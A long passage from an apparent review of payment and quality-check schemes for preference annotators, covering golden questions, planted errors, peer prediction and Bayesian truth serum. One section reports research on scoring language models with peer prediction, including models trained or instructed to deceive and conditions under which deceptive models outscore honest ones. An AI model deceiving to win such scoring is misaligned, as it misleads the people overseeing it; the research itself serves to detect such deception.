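Asking annotators the same question again seems the best fit for preferences, since it compares each annotator only with themselves and so leaves them free to disagree with others. Its advantage depends on careful people being consistent. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main calculations, meaning careful people repeat 99% of their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their answers after three days. If they were all paying attention, δ is 0.64 and the check needs about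 1,900 repeats instead of 60. A shorter delay would raise agreement, but partly because people would remember what they clicked.

An annotator who lies consistently also passes a check that repeats questions. Someone who reverses every judgement, always picks the longer response or always favours one political party will give the same answer both times. Swapping the two responses on the repeat catches people who always click left, but none of these others. Known-answer items catch someone who reverses every judgement, but they miss an attacker who lies on a single topic unless some of the items cover that topic.

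### Choosing good known-answer items

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for known-answer items, which they call golden questions. The answer must be nearly certain, because an annotator who fails a disputed item could be careless or have different taste. The items must also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators treat them the same way.

Their method scores every unlabelled pair with an existing reward model and selects the pairs where the model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the existing labels on over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest having experts filter the selection, which seems wise. If the model confidently favours length over accuracy, annotators who notice the mistake would lose their bonus on unfiltered items.

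Liu, Cai and colleagues tested such items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. For each of nine prompts, participants judged which of two responses was safer. Two of the prompts were checks, and participants who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden questions as checks, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

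Those who passed the golden questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven prompts, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The golden questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. The test was small, though, and someone answering at random has a 25% chance of passing two checks. All the other prompts had fairly clear answers, so the test provides little evidence about close calls. Since everyone was offered the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

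### When the AI is nearly always right

Many labelling platforms now show annotators an AI's suggested answer to review and correct. Suppose checking a suggestion costs 10 cents of effort and reveals any error, and the developer pays for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong on a share p of items, checking raises the chance of payment by p, so the payment must be at least 10 cents divided by p to make checking worthwhile. The minimum is 50 cents when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, $2 at 5% and $10 at 1%. At a 1% error rate, an annotator who accepts every suggestion without reading it still collects 99% of the full pay.

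Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may respond by accepting occasional failures, delaying the new AI or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to other payment rules. They prove that as the AI's error rate p falls, expected pay for risk-neutral annotators must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under a linear contract, and to log(1/p) under any rule that rewards only accuracy. The logarithmic bound also applies to pay based on known-answer items drawn from the ordinary work and to pay for agreeing with other annotators. When p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) doubles.

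The general result is limited because its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A developer who knows that the AI errs on 1% of items could check 1,000 of an annotator's answers and pay $105 if at most three are wrong. An annotator who accepted every AI answer would leave about ten errors and get the bonus about 1% of the time, so roughly 10 cents per item would be enough to make checking worthwhile. But the developer needs 1,000 known answers for each annotator, and more as the AI improves.

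Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The developer replaces a random share ρ of the AI's suggestions with wrong ones and pays a bonus b for each one that the annotator corrects. The annotator then chooses the effort e at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is how much the annotator values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how burdensome that extra effort is. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear. If the developer plants errors in 5% of items and pays just over $2 for each correction, checking an item earns just over 10 cents on average, however good the AI is. Annotators who can't tell planted errors from real ones will catch the real ones too.

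Developers can create these errors by altering the AI's output, or they can reuse real mistakes that people have corrected, which look more natural but are in limited supply. For preference labels, the error must also be clear, so developers can only use pairs with an agreed answer. If annotators consult their own chatbot, the developer doesn't control its suggestions. Yin and colleagues suggest adding tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, although this changes the mix of tasks.

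In their simulations, planting errors and carefully choosing which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated annotators chose their effort according to the model's own formula, so these savings are not evidence that real people would respond to the bonus.

Experiments with people give bonuses only mixed support. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. A performance bonus had no consistent effect, and the earlier studies the paper cites have mixed results on whether performance pay helps. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correction themselves, so making corrections easier may help more than paying for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports fact-checking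 experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. This over-reliance was smaller when they saw only search results and quoted evidence.

### When annotators recognise the checks

Annotators who can recognise a check can work carefully on that item and guess on the rest. Yin and colleagues show that an annotator's incentive to be careful depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking item is a check. Suppose 5% of items contain planted errors and annotators spot half of these at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the remaining items are then checks, so the bonus has to rise from $2 to about $3.90 to have the same effect. If annotators can spot every check, no bonus will make them careful on the other items.

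Colluders can identify checks that none of them could recognise alone. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of workers can exploit the limited number of known-answer items by pooling what they have seen. For example, suppose ten of 200 annotators collude, each of 10,000 ordinary pairs goes to three random annotators, and everyone sees the same 50 known-answer items. About 66 of the ordinary pairs will go to two or more colluders, and about one will go to three. No ordinary pair goes to more than three annotators, so any item that four colluders have seen must be a check.

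Developers can make it harder for a ring of annotators to pool their knowledge of the checks by giving each annotator different checks and replacing them often, which is easier if a reward model proposes new ones. Repeated pairs are harder to pool because each annotator can have different ones, but a single annotator can pass these checks by recording their own answers.

Checks can still help train annotators even when everyone recognises them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared several standard methods for improving quality in an image-labelling task. Only one worked, which was to include openly marked known-answer items that gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy. For preference labels, such feedback would also teach annotators the developer's preferences. This helps if annotators are meant to apply the developer's standards,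 but distorts the data if they are meant to report their own preferences.

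## Paying annotators by comparing them with one another

A developer can pay annotators according to how their labels relate statistically to other annotators' labels. This method, which economists call peer prediction, doesn't require known answers, so it can be used on every item. Economists look for payments with a truthful equilibrium, in which no annotator gains by lying as long as the others are honest.

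### Why pay for agreement favours the expected answer

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays annotators whenever their label matches a colleague's on the same item. Suppose annotators judge whether responses are safe, 90% of the responses are safe, and each annotator is right 80% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses. Ada reads a response and thinks it is unsafe. Because unsafe responses are rare, there is only a 31% chance that she is right, and a 38% chance that Ben will also call it unsafe. She does better to report "safe", which matches Ben's label 62% of the time. If Ben reasons the same way, they will both mark everything safe, agree every time and have no reason to read the responses.

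Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, give the condition under which output agreement rewards honesty. For every label an annotator might arrive at, a colleague must be most likely to give the same label. This condition usually holds when the two labels are about equally common, but it tends to fail for rare labels, which are often the ones a developer most wants to know about.

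Preference labels have an advantage here because the developer can randomize which response appears on the left, so neither "A" nor "B" is more likely in advance. But an annotator who knows that most people like long responses can still earn more by predicting the majority's choice than by reporting an unusual preference.

### Treating a label as a forecast

Paying annotators for agreeing with one another goes wrong because it ignores what everyone expected before reading. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) corrected for this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* by turning each report into a forecast of someone else's report and paying for its accuracy.

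In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Raters like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A rater who liked a product should therefore expect another rater to like it with a probability of 71%, and a rater who disliked it should still put that chance at 54%. Raters don't have to work this out. They report only whether they liked the product, and the organiser converts the report into a forecast of 71% or 54%. The organiser then looks at a second rater's report and pays the first rater

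score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's report)

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their highest expected score when the forecast matches what they really believe. A rater who disliked the product and admits it has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

while lying gives

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

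The same rater would have lied under output agreement. The negative scores are harmless because the organiser can multiply all the scores and add a constant.

Raters have little incentive to try the product, though. Someone who always reports "liked it" averages −0.656 points, while an honest rater averages −0.632. If a rater values the effort of trying the product at 10 cents, the organiser has to pay about $4.10 per point to make trying it worthwhile. At that rate, a rater's pay can vary by about $3.70 depending on what the second rater reports.

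The method also depends on an assumption Miller and colleagues make, that the organiser and all the raters know how common good products are and how often raters like each kind. If one rater in the example privately believes that 80% of products are good, then after a bad experience this rater still sees a 66% chance that another rater will like the product. Under the organiser's scores, anyone who puts that chance above 63% does best to report "liked it", so this rater hides the bad experience. An organiser can estimate the numbers from past reviews, but everyone has to accept the estimates.

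Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If all raters report "liked it" without trying the product, each scores −0.34, much better than honest raters do. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium, and redesigns the payment for two-answer questions so that honesty pays best.

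### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the need to know the numbers in advance by using the fact that annotators label many items. Their rule pays a bonus for agreeing on the same item and deducts a penalty for agreeing across different items. In its simplest form,

payment = [Ada and Ben match on the same item] − [Ada's label on one other item matches Ben's on another]

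where each bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. A longer version replaces the penalty with the rate of agreement that their overall frequencies of each label would produce by chance.

Suppose Ada and Ben are each right 80% of the time and the two answers are equally common. On the same item, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Across different items, their labels are independent and match 50% of the time. Honest labelling therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If Ada always gives the same answer, she matches Ben just as often on different items as on the same one, so she earns 0 on average.

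The table compares this rule with plain agreement when Ben labels honestly. In the lopsided batch, 90% of responses are safe.

| Ada's behaviour | Agreement, balanced batch | Agreement, lopsided batch | Bonus minus penalty, balanced batch | Bonus minus penalty, lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.065 |
| Always "safe" | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
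| Reverses every label | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.065 |

The general formula is

expected payment = 2 × w × (1 − w) × r(Ada) × r(Ben)

where w is the share of items whose correct answer is "safe" and r is reliability on the scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Bonald and Combes use the same product of reliabilities to recover annotators' accuracies from their agreement rates. Here it determines pay, so an annotator who reads only half the items earns half as much.

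If reading an item takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the developer has to pay at least 56 cents per point in the balanced batch and $1.54 in the lopsided one. If 99% of responses were safe, the minimum would be about $14 per point. The minimum is lowest for shuffled preference pairs, where both labels are equally common. Individual payments can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to each. In the balanced batch, that raises the average cost of a label from 10 cents to about 66 cents.

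Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof relies on every way of turning an opinion into a label being a mixture of four strategies: reporting the opinion, reversing it, always saying "safe" and always saying "unsafe". The expected payment is the same mixture of the four strategies' expected payments. Since honest reporting earns a positive amount, reversing loses that amount and the constant answers earn nothing, no mixture earns more than honest reporting. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, even when annotators differ in ability and treat some items differently from others.

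If everyone reverses their labels, the two negative reliabilities multiply to a positive number, so everyone earns as much as they would by being honest. This is the same mirror-image problem as in the Dawid-Skene model. A few trustworthy annotators can solve it here, even if the developer doesn't know who they are. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to someone who always reports truthfully and does better than guessing.

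The guarantee holds only if every annotator who tries does better than guessing, nobody knows whose labels will be compared with theirs, and annotators can't tell on which items their colleagues will be less accurate. If Ben is right 95% of the time, Ada's honest work earns 0.27, but if he is right 60% of the time, it earns only 0.06. If she could tell these items apart, she would save her effort for the ones where she expects her colleague to be accurate.

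### More than two answers

When annotators also grade the strength of their preference, two careful people will often choose neighbouring grades, and a rule that counts only exact matches ignores this. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, decides from the data which combinations count as agreement. For each pair of labels it calculates

Δ = (how often the combination occurs on the same item) − (how often it would occur by chance)

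If Ada answers "A slightly better" and Ben answers "A much better" on 10% of items, and chance alone would produce that combination on 6%, then Δ is 0.04. Because Δ is positive, the combination counts as a match. The developer pays the bonus and deducts the penalty as before. With two labels and honest annotators who do better than guessing, this is the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule.

An honest annotator's expected payment is the sum of the positive values of Δ. In the balanced example, both annotators say "safe" on 34% of items when chance would give 25%, and the same is true of "unsafe", so the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the labels were independent, every Δ would be zero. The payment therefore measures how much one annotator's label helps predict the other's, which is a form of mutual information. Shannon's standard version uses logarithms instead. Random guessing and merged grades can reduce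 the information in a label but can't add any, so careless or distorted reports don't raise the average payment.

The developer has to know the values of Δ or estimate them accurately, so many items need labels from at least two people. Five grades give 25 possible pairs of grades, and some will be too rare to classify reliably in a small batch.

### When annotators care about more than average pay

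All these rules make honesty the best choice on average, but an annotator may care more about staying above the score at which a platform stops offering work. Suppose Ada and Ben each label two items from the balanced batch under correlated agreement, with each item used once for the bonus and once for the penalty. Ada's average score can range from −1 to 1. If she is honest, she has a 5% chance of getting −1. If she always gives the same answer, she cannot get −1. An annotator whose priority is to avoid the worst score will therefore choose the constant answer, even though it lowers their expected score from 0.18 to 0.

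Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, stochastic dominance. Under this guarantee, an annotator is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by lying. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whether they dislike risk or are working towards a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues show that several well-known payment rules fail this test unless strong assumptions hold.

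A lottery can repair any of these rules. The developer converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes a 59% chance. With only two outcomes, anyone who wants the prize will maximise the chance of winning it. But luck then has much more influence on pay. Zhang and colleagues measure a rule's sensitivity, defined as how much the expected score changes with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Replacing an output-agreement score over 100 items with one lottery cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Holding a small lottery for each group of items recovers some of the loss.

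Their own rule, enforced agreement, works without a lottery. The developer fixes how many of each label an annotator's batch should contain, say 50 of each. If Ada submits 60 "safe" labels and 40 "unsafe" ones, the developer changes ten randomly chosen "safe" labels to "unsafe" for scoring, then pays her for plain agreement with a colleague. Overusing the popular answer no longer helps. Because the counts are fixed, each false label displaces an honest one elsewhere in the batch, and both changes make a match less likely. The guarantee holds for two labels if a colleague is more likely to give a label when the annotator saw it too, but it doesn't extend to three or more.

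In simulations based on two real crowdsourcing datasets, enforced agreement was usually the most sensitive of the two-label rules that met the stronger standard. Another rule did slightly better when the split between the two answers was within about three percentage points of even. Shuffled preference pairs fall in that range, and plain agreement meets the stronger standard for them if annotators' labels are positively correlated and shuffling makes neither answer more likely in advance. Enforced agreement's quota matters more for labels like "safe" and "unsafe".

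Zhang and colleagues also simulated 50 workers who chose how much effort to make. The cheapest way to get high effort was to combine enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above a cutoff. This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that paying per correct check works better than paying for reaching a pass mark, but their annotators dislike risk, while the simulated workers cared only about average pay minus effort. The simulation also didn't allow negative payments, so under a linear contract the developer couldn't recover what careless workers earned by chance.

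### Why comparisons need a different rule

The penalty in the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule is meant to measure chance agreement, but it does so only if the items are alike before anyone reads them and their answers are independent. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are not independent. If response X beats response Y, then Y is probably weak, so a third response Z will probably beat it too. With three responses in random order of quality, learning that X is better than Y raises the chance that Z is better than Y from 50% to 67%. An annotator's labels on different pairs are therefore related even without cheating, and the penalty no longer measures chance agreement.

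Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turned this relationship into a payment. Ada says whether X beats Y, Ben says whether Z beats Y, and Cy says whether Z beats X. Ada's payment is

payment = 2 × ([Ada's answer matches Ben's] − [Ada's answer matches Cy's])

If Ada thinks X beats Y, then X is probably good, Y is probably poor, or both. If Y is poor, Z is more likely to beat it, so Ben is more likely to answer yes too. If X is good, Z is more likely to lose to it, so Cy is more likely to answer no. Both possibilities favour an honest yes from Ada. If she thinks Y is better, the same reasoning favours an honest no.

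Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order, and annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If Ada answers honestly, her answers match Ben's 58% of the time and Cy's 42% of the time, and she earns 0.33 on average. She would average −0.33 by reversing her answers and 0 by always saying yes.

The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if X beats Y more than half the time and Y beats Z more than half the time, then X beats Z more often than X beats Y or Y beats Z. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. For example, if three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each beats the next one down 73% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88% of the time.

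The proof relies on the fact that if X really is better than Y, then Z, whatever its quality, beats Y more often than it beats X. An honest yes from Ada is then more likely to match Ben's answer than Cy's. Before anyone reads the responses, Ben and Cy are each equally likely to say yes or no, so Ada can't gain from a default answer. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that no symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same strategy, pays more than honesty, and that the only other one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reverses their labels.

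In effect, the payment rewards Ada for helping three comparisons form a consistent ranking rather than a circle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Changing an honest label can only lower the chance that the three labels are consistent.

Each annotator needs to label only one pair, which suits sparse preference data. But for every pair, other annotators must compare both responses with a third. Adding the missing comparisons can require up to six times as many labels, and the rule doesn't work for datasets with only two responses per prompt. The proof also assumes that the responses seem equally promising beforehand and that all annotators observe the same underlying ranking with some noise. Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payments on existing data about sushi preferences and from the music service Last.fm. The payments still favored honest reports, although neither dataset fits the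 assumptions perfectly.

### Paying for agreement on rankings

If annotators rank several responses at once, a simpler payment may be enough. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay each annotator

score = pairs ordered the same way as a colleague − pairs ordered the opposite way

added up over all colleagues. The score is based on Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. If Ada ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them X, W, Y, Z, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Ada gets 4 points from the comparison with Ben.

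This method pays annotators for agreeing, with no penalty, an approach that failed badly when 90% of responses were safe. It can work here because the responses are shuffled, so Ada has no reason to expect Ben to rank W above X before she reads them. Once she has read them, her own ranking is her best guess at his.

That last step assumes order consistency. For any two responses, any set of impressions that puts them in their true order must be more probable than the same impressions with only those two swapped. Common ranking models satisfy this, including Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. Annotators may differ in how noisy their judgement is, and they may know much more about the responses than they report. For example, an annotator with a detailed opinion of every response still does best to submit the ranking that follows from it.

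Chen and colleagues prove that honest rankings meet the stochastic-dominance standard. They start from any false ranking and correct it by swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison. Ada gains two points for every other annotator who shares her view of that pair and loses two for every one who doesn't. A majority of any size is more likely to agree with Ada than to disagree, so each swap improves the whole distribution of her scores.

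Annotators could still coordinate by all submitting the same order, such as the order in which the responses appear on screen. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator. If no shared feature is left to coordinate on, no set of strategies pays more than honesty, and the only one that pays as much is for all annotators to reverse their rankings. But shuffling can't remove a signal that is easy to judge, such as length, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment works less well when annotators can rank by something other than quality.

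The researchers simulated 25 annotators who each ranked 30 items. Honest annotators were at least as likely to reach every score as annotators who submitted a random ranking. The researchers then used the SUSHI dataset, in which real people ranked ten kinds of sushi by taste. Observed rankings usually earned more than random ones, but random rankings were more likely to reach some scores. This is unsurprising because people's tastes in sushi differ. A ranking's average payment fell steadily as the researchers made it worse by randomly swapping neighbouring items.

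In simulations with enough items to rank, the score was also more sensitive to an annotator's noise than six alternatives, including the linked-pair rule. But a pair can affect pay only if at least two annotators have ranked it. The linked-pair rule doesn't require this, so it suits datasets in which each comparison has a single label.

Both proofs assume that annotators have already formed an opinion and only have to decide whether to report it. For preference labels, most of the effort goes into forming the opinion. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth, under the same assumptions that reward modelling uses. They define three properties that a good payment should have, which they call uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility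 and effort competitiveness. Judging by the names, labelling without reading shouldn't be an equilibrium, and the payment should reward honesty and effort. They propose a payment, Acyclic Peer Agreement, that is meant to have all three properties, but they write only that they "hope to prove" this.

### Scoring language models instead of people

Language models also produce answers that are hard to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score them, with a logarithmic payment similar to that of Miller and colleagues. Several participant models answer a question. A separate expert model, which can be much weaker, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read gets

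score = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If the answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, the participant scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the estimate falls from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69. When the expert's probabilities are right, the average score is the Shannon mutual information between the two answers. The expert only has to estimate how much one answer helps predict the other, not judge which is correct.

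Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium and no equilibrium has a higher payoff. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as the pools of participants and experts are large and come from the same population.

The main training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The researchers first lowered its accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore the accuracy with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the answer with the higher peer-prediction score as the preferred one. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and the only expert had 135 million parameters. DPO recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a language model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even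 when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The method was most useful when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Direct judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than a hundred times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its predictions more. The method also detected a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF, without being instructed to deceive.

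Other results are less favourable. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.24, so a developer with a strong, trusted judge would do better to use it directly. In comparisons between honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and size explained only part of the variation.

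The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. Across models and subject areas, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Most preference labels concern taste and style, which have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

Deceptive models could also win if there were enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. The results were better with a smaller expert, although they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

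*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which several language models judge another model's answers, and each receives a score based on its agreement with the other judges. According to the paper's analysis, honest judging is an equilibrium. The scheme works without training the models further.

### Evidence from people

None of these studies paid annotators by such a rule to label data for a reward model. Both sets of SUSHI tests calculated what people would have earned for answers they had already given, so the payments could not have influenced those answers. Zhang and colleagues simulated their workers, and Qiu and colleagues used language models as participants.

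The closest evidence comes from a Mechanical Turk experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Kong and colleagues describe. Some workers received peer-prediction payments for reporting a signal, while others received a flat fee. Workers told the truth more often for the flat fee, although the peer-prediction payments should have worked as designed because the organisers knew the exact probabilities that the method of Miller and colleagues requires.

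Kong and colleagues point out that the workers were told what each combination of reports would pay, but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A developer would have good reason to explain this. The task also took almost no effort, because the workers only had to report a signal they were given. They had nothing to gain by lying under a flat fee, but an annotator with two long responses to read can save effort by skipping them. The experiment didn't test whether peer prediction would prevent that.

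## Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

The payment that Miller and colleagues proposed works only if the organiser already knows how well one person's report predicts another's. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that does not need this knowledge. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. The payment favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

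### Two scores

Someone who chooses answer k earns an information score of

ln(actual share choosing k / geometric mean of the predicted shares for k)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The same person also earns a prediction score of

α × sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)]

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α can be any positive number, and is 1 in the examples below.

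Suppose 30% of annotators choose response A and 70% choose B, after everyone predicted a split of 15% to 85%. Those who chose A earn ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for their answer, and those who chose B earn ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Everyone also gets the same prediction score, 0.30 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.85/0.70) = −0.07. Adding the two scores gives 0.62 for each annotator who chose A and −0.27 for each who chose B. The minority therefore earns more here, whereas a scheme that paid annotators only for agreeing with each other would have paid the minority less than half as often as the majority.

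When α is 1, the scores always add up to zero across the group, so the scheme only moves money between annotators. The developer still has to set base pay high enough to cover individual annotators' losses.

### Why honest people expect to be underestimated

The payment relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose all annotators believe, before reading a pair, that A is equally likely to appeal to 20% or 60% of people. Someone who reads the pair and prefers A now thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the 20% case, so they expect A to get 50% of the labels. Someone who prefers B expects A to get 33%.

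Annotators on each side expect the crowd to underestimate the share who agree with them. An annotator who prefers A expects it to get 50%, but can work out that those who prefer B will predict a lower share for A, so the average prediction should be below 50%. Likewise, an annotator who prefers B expects it to get 67%, but knows that those who prefer A will predict only 50% for it.

The table gives the expected information scores in a large group where everyone else is honest.

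| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Has not read the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expected to choose A | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Expected score for answering A | 0.11 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Expected score for answering B | −0.19 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

An annotator who doesn't read also makes a worse prediction. Their two scores combined average at most about −0.14, while honest annotators average zero. If reading takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the developer has to pay at least 74 cents per point to make reading worthwhile.

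The argument needs a common prior, meaning everyone starts with the same beliefs, though the developer needn't know them. Suppose one annotator in the example prefers A but is convinced, after years of having unusual tastes, that only 20% of people will agree. This annotator expects a score of −0.59 for answering A and 0.24 for answering B, so lying is the better choice. Prelec's model also implies that people with the same opinion make the same prediction. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, write that they know of no scenario where such an assumption is reasonable.

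Honesty is also only sure to be the best strategy in a large group. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014; a corrected version of a 2012 paper) gives an example with three people. There is a 70% chance that 80% of people like an item, and a 30% chance that only 10% do. In a large group, someone who likes the item can expect the best score by saying so. With three people, that person's expected score is −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. The group size needed depends on people's prior beliefs, so a developer who doesn't know those beliefs can't calculate it. A single prediction of 0% or 100% can also produce an unlimited penalty.

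Few preference datasets have anything like a large group for each pair. MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, has more than most.

### Versions for small groups

The robust Bayesian truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes works with three or more people and never pays a negative amount. It asks for the same two reports. To pay Ada, the developer takes Ben's prediction for A and moves it up if Ada chose A, or down if she chose B. The size of the move is Ben's prediction or one minus it, whichever is smaller. The result, y, counts as Ada's forecast of Cy's answer and earns

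2y − y² if Cy chose A, or 1 − y² if Cy chose B

Ada also earns a second amount for her own prediction, by the same formula. Suppose Ada likes the item in the three-person example and predicts that 76% will like it, while Ben dislikes it and predicts 34%. The developer moves Ben's prediction up by 34 points to 68%. If Cy likes the item, Ada earns 0.90 for the adjusted forecast and 0.94 for her own. Before she knows what the others reported, she expects 0.79 from the adjusted forecast if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

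This works because a forecast's expected score falls with the square of its distance from the forecaster's true belief. If Ada likes the item, her belief about Cy would be above Ben's prediction even if she saw that prediction. The upward and downward moves are equally long, so the upward one always ends closer to her belief. The proof covers only questions with two answers and still requires a common prior.

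In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop that requirement by asking each person for one prediction before they see the item and another afterwards. If the prediction for A goes up, the person must have preferred A. This requires the developer to be able to get the first prediction before the annotator forms any opinion of the item.

The peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues requires no predictions. The developer pays Ada C/R − C when her answer matches Ben's, where R is the share of earlier reports that gave her answer, and deducts C when the answers differ. A matching answer therefore pays more if it was rarer among earlier reports.

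This fixes the problem with plain agreement in the safety-labelling example, where 90% of responses were safe and annotators were right 80% of the time. About 26% of labels are then "unsafe", so with C set to 1, a match on "unsafe" pays 3.85 and a match on "safe" pays 1.35. When Ada thinks a response is unsafe, there is a 38% chance that Ben agrees. She expects 0.38 × 3.85 − 1 = 0.48 for answering "unsafe" and −0.17 for answering "safe". If she doesn't read the response, she expects zero for either answer.

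For this to work, seeing an answer must raise Ada's estimate of how common that answer is by a larger factor than her estimate for any other answer. With two answers, this holds whenever annotators' honest labels are positively correlated. R must also be close to what annotators believe before they read the item. When it isn't, they may report an answer that R underrepresents without looking at the item. Faltings and colleagues prove that R still approaches the true distribution if annotators' beliefs are more accurate than the published figures.

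When preference pairs are shuffled, A and B each get half the labels across all pairs. If a developer calculates R from all pairs together, every match therefore pays the same amount, and the peer truth serum simply rewards agreement. It would reward an unusual preference properly only if R were calculated for that particular pair, which requires many labels for it.

### What a prediction question would cost

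If judging a pair takes two minutes and predicting other people's choices takes another ten seconds, the 40,000 predictions for a dataset the size of MultiPref would add about 111 hours, or 8% more working time. That is affordable, and four annotators per pair are enough for the robust version of Bayesian truth serum.

A developer who collects one label per pair would need two more annotators for each pair. For 10,000 pairs, working time would rise from 333 hours to about 1,083, and nearly all of the increase would come from the extra labels. The original version might need dozens of annotators per pair.

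Grades such as "A slightly better" make the question harder, because an annotator who sees five grades has to predict four shares (the fifth follows from the others). Faltings and colleagues warn that such reports can "significantly inflate the effort" of respondents. Lehmann (2024), a review of these payments, lists data labelling among the possible uses of the truth serum and suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

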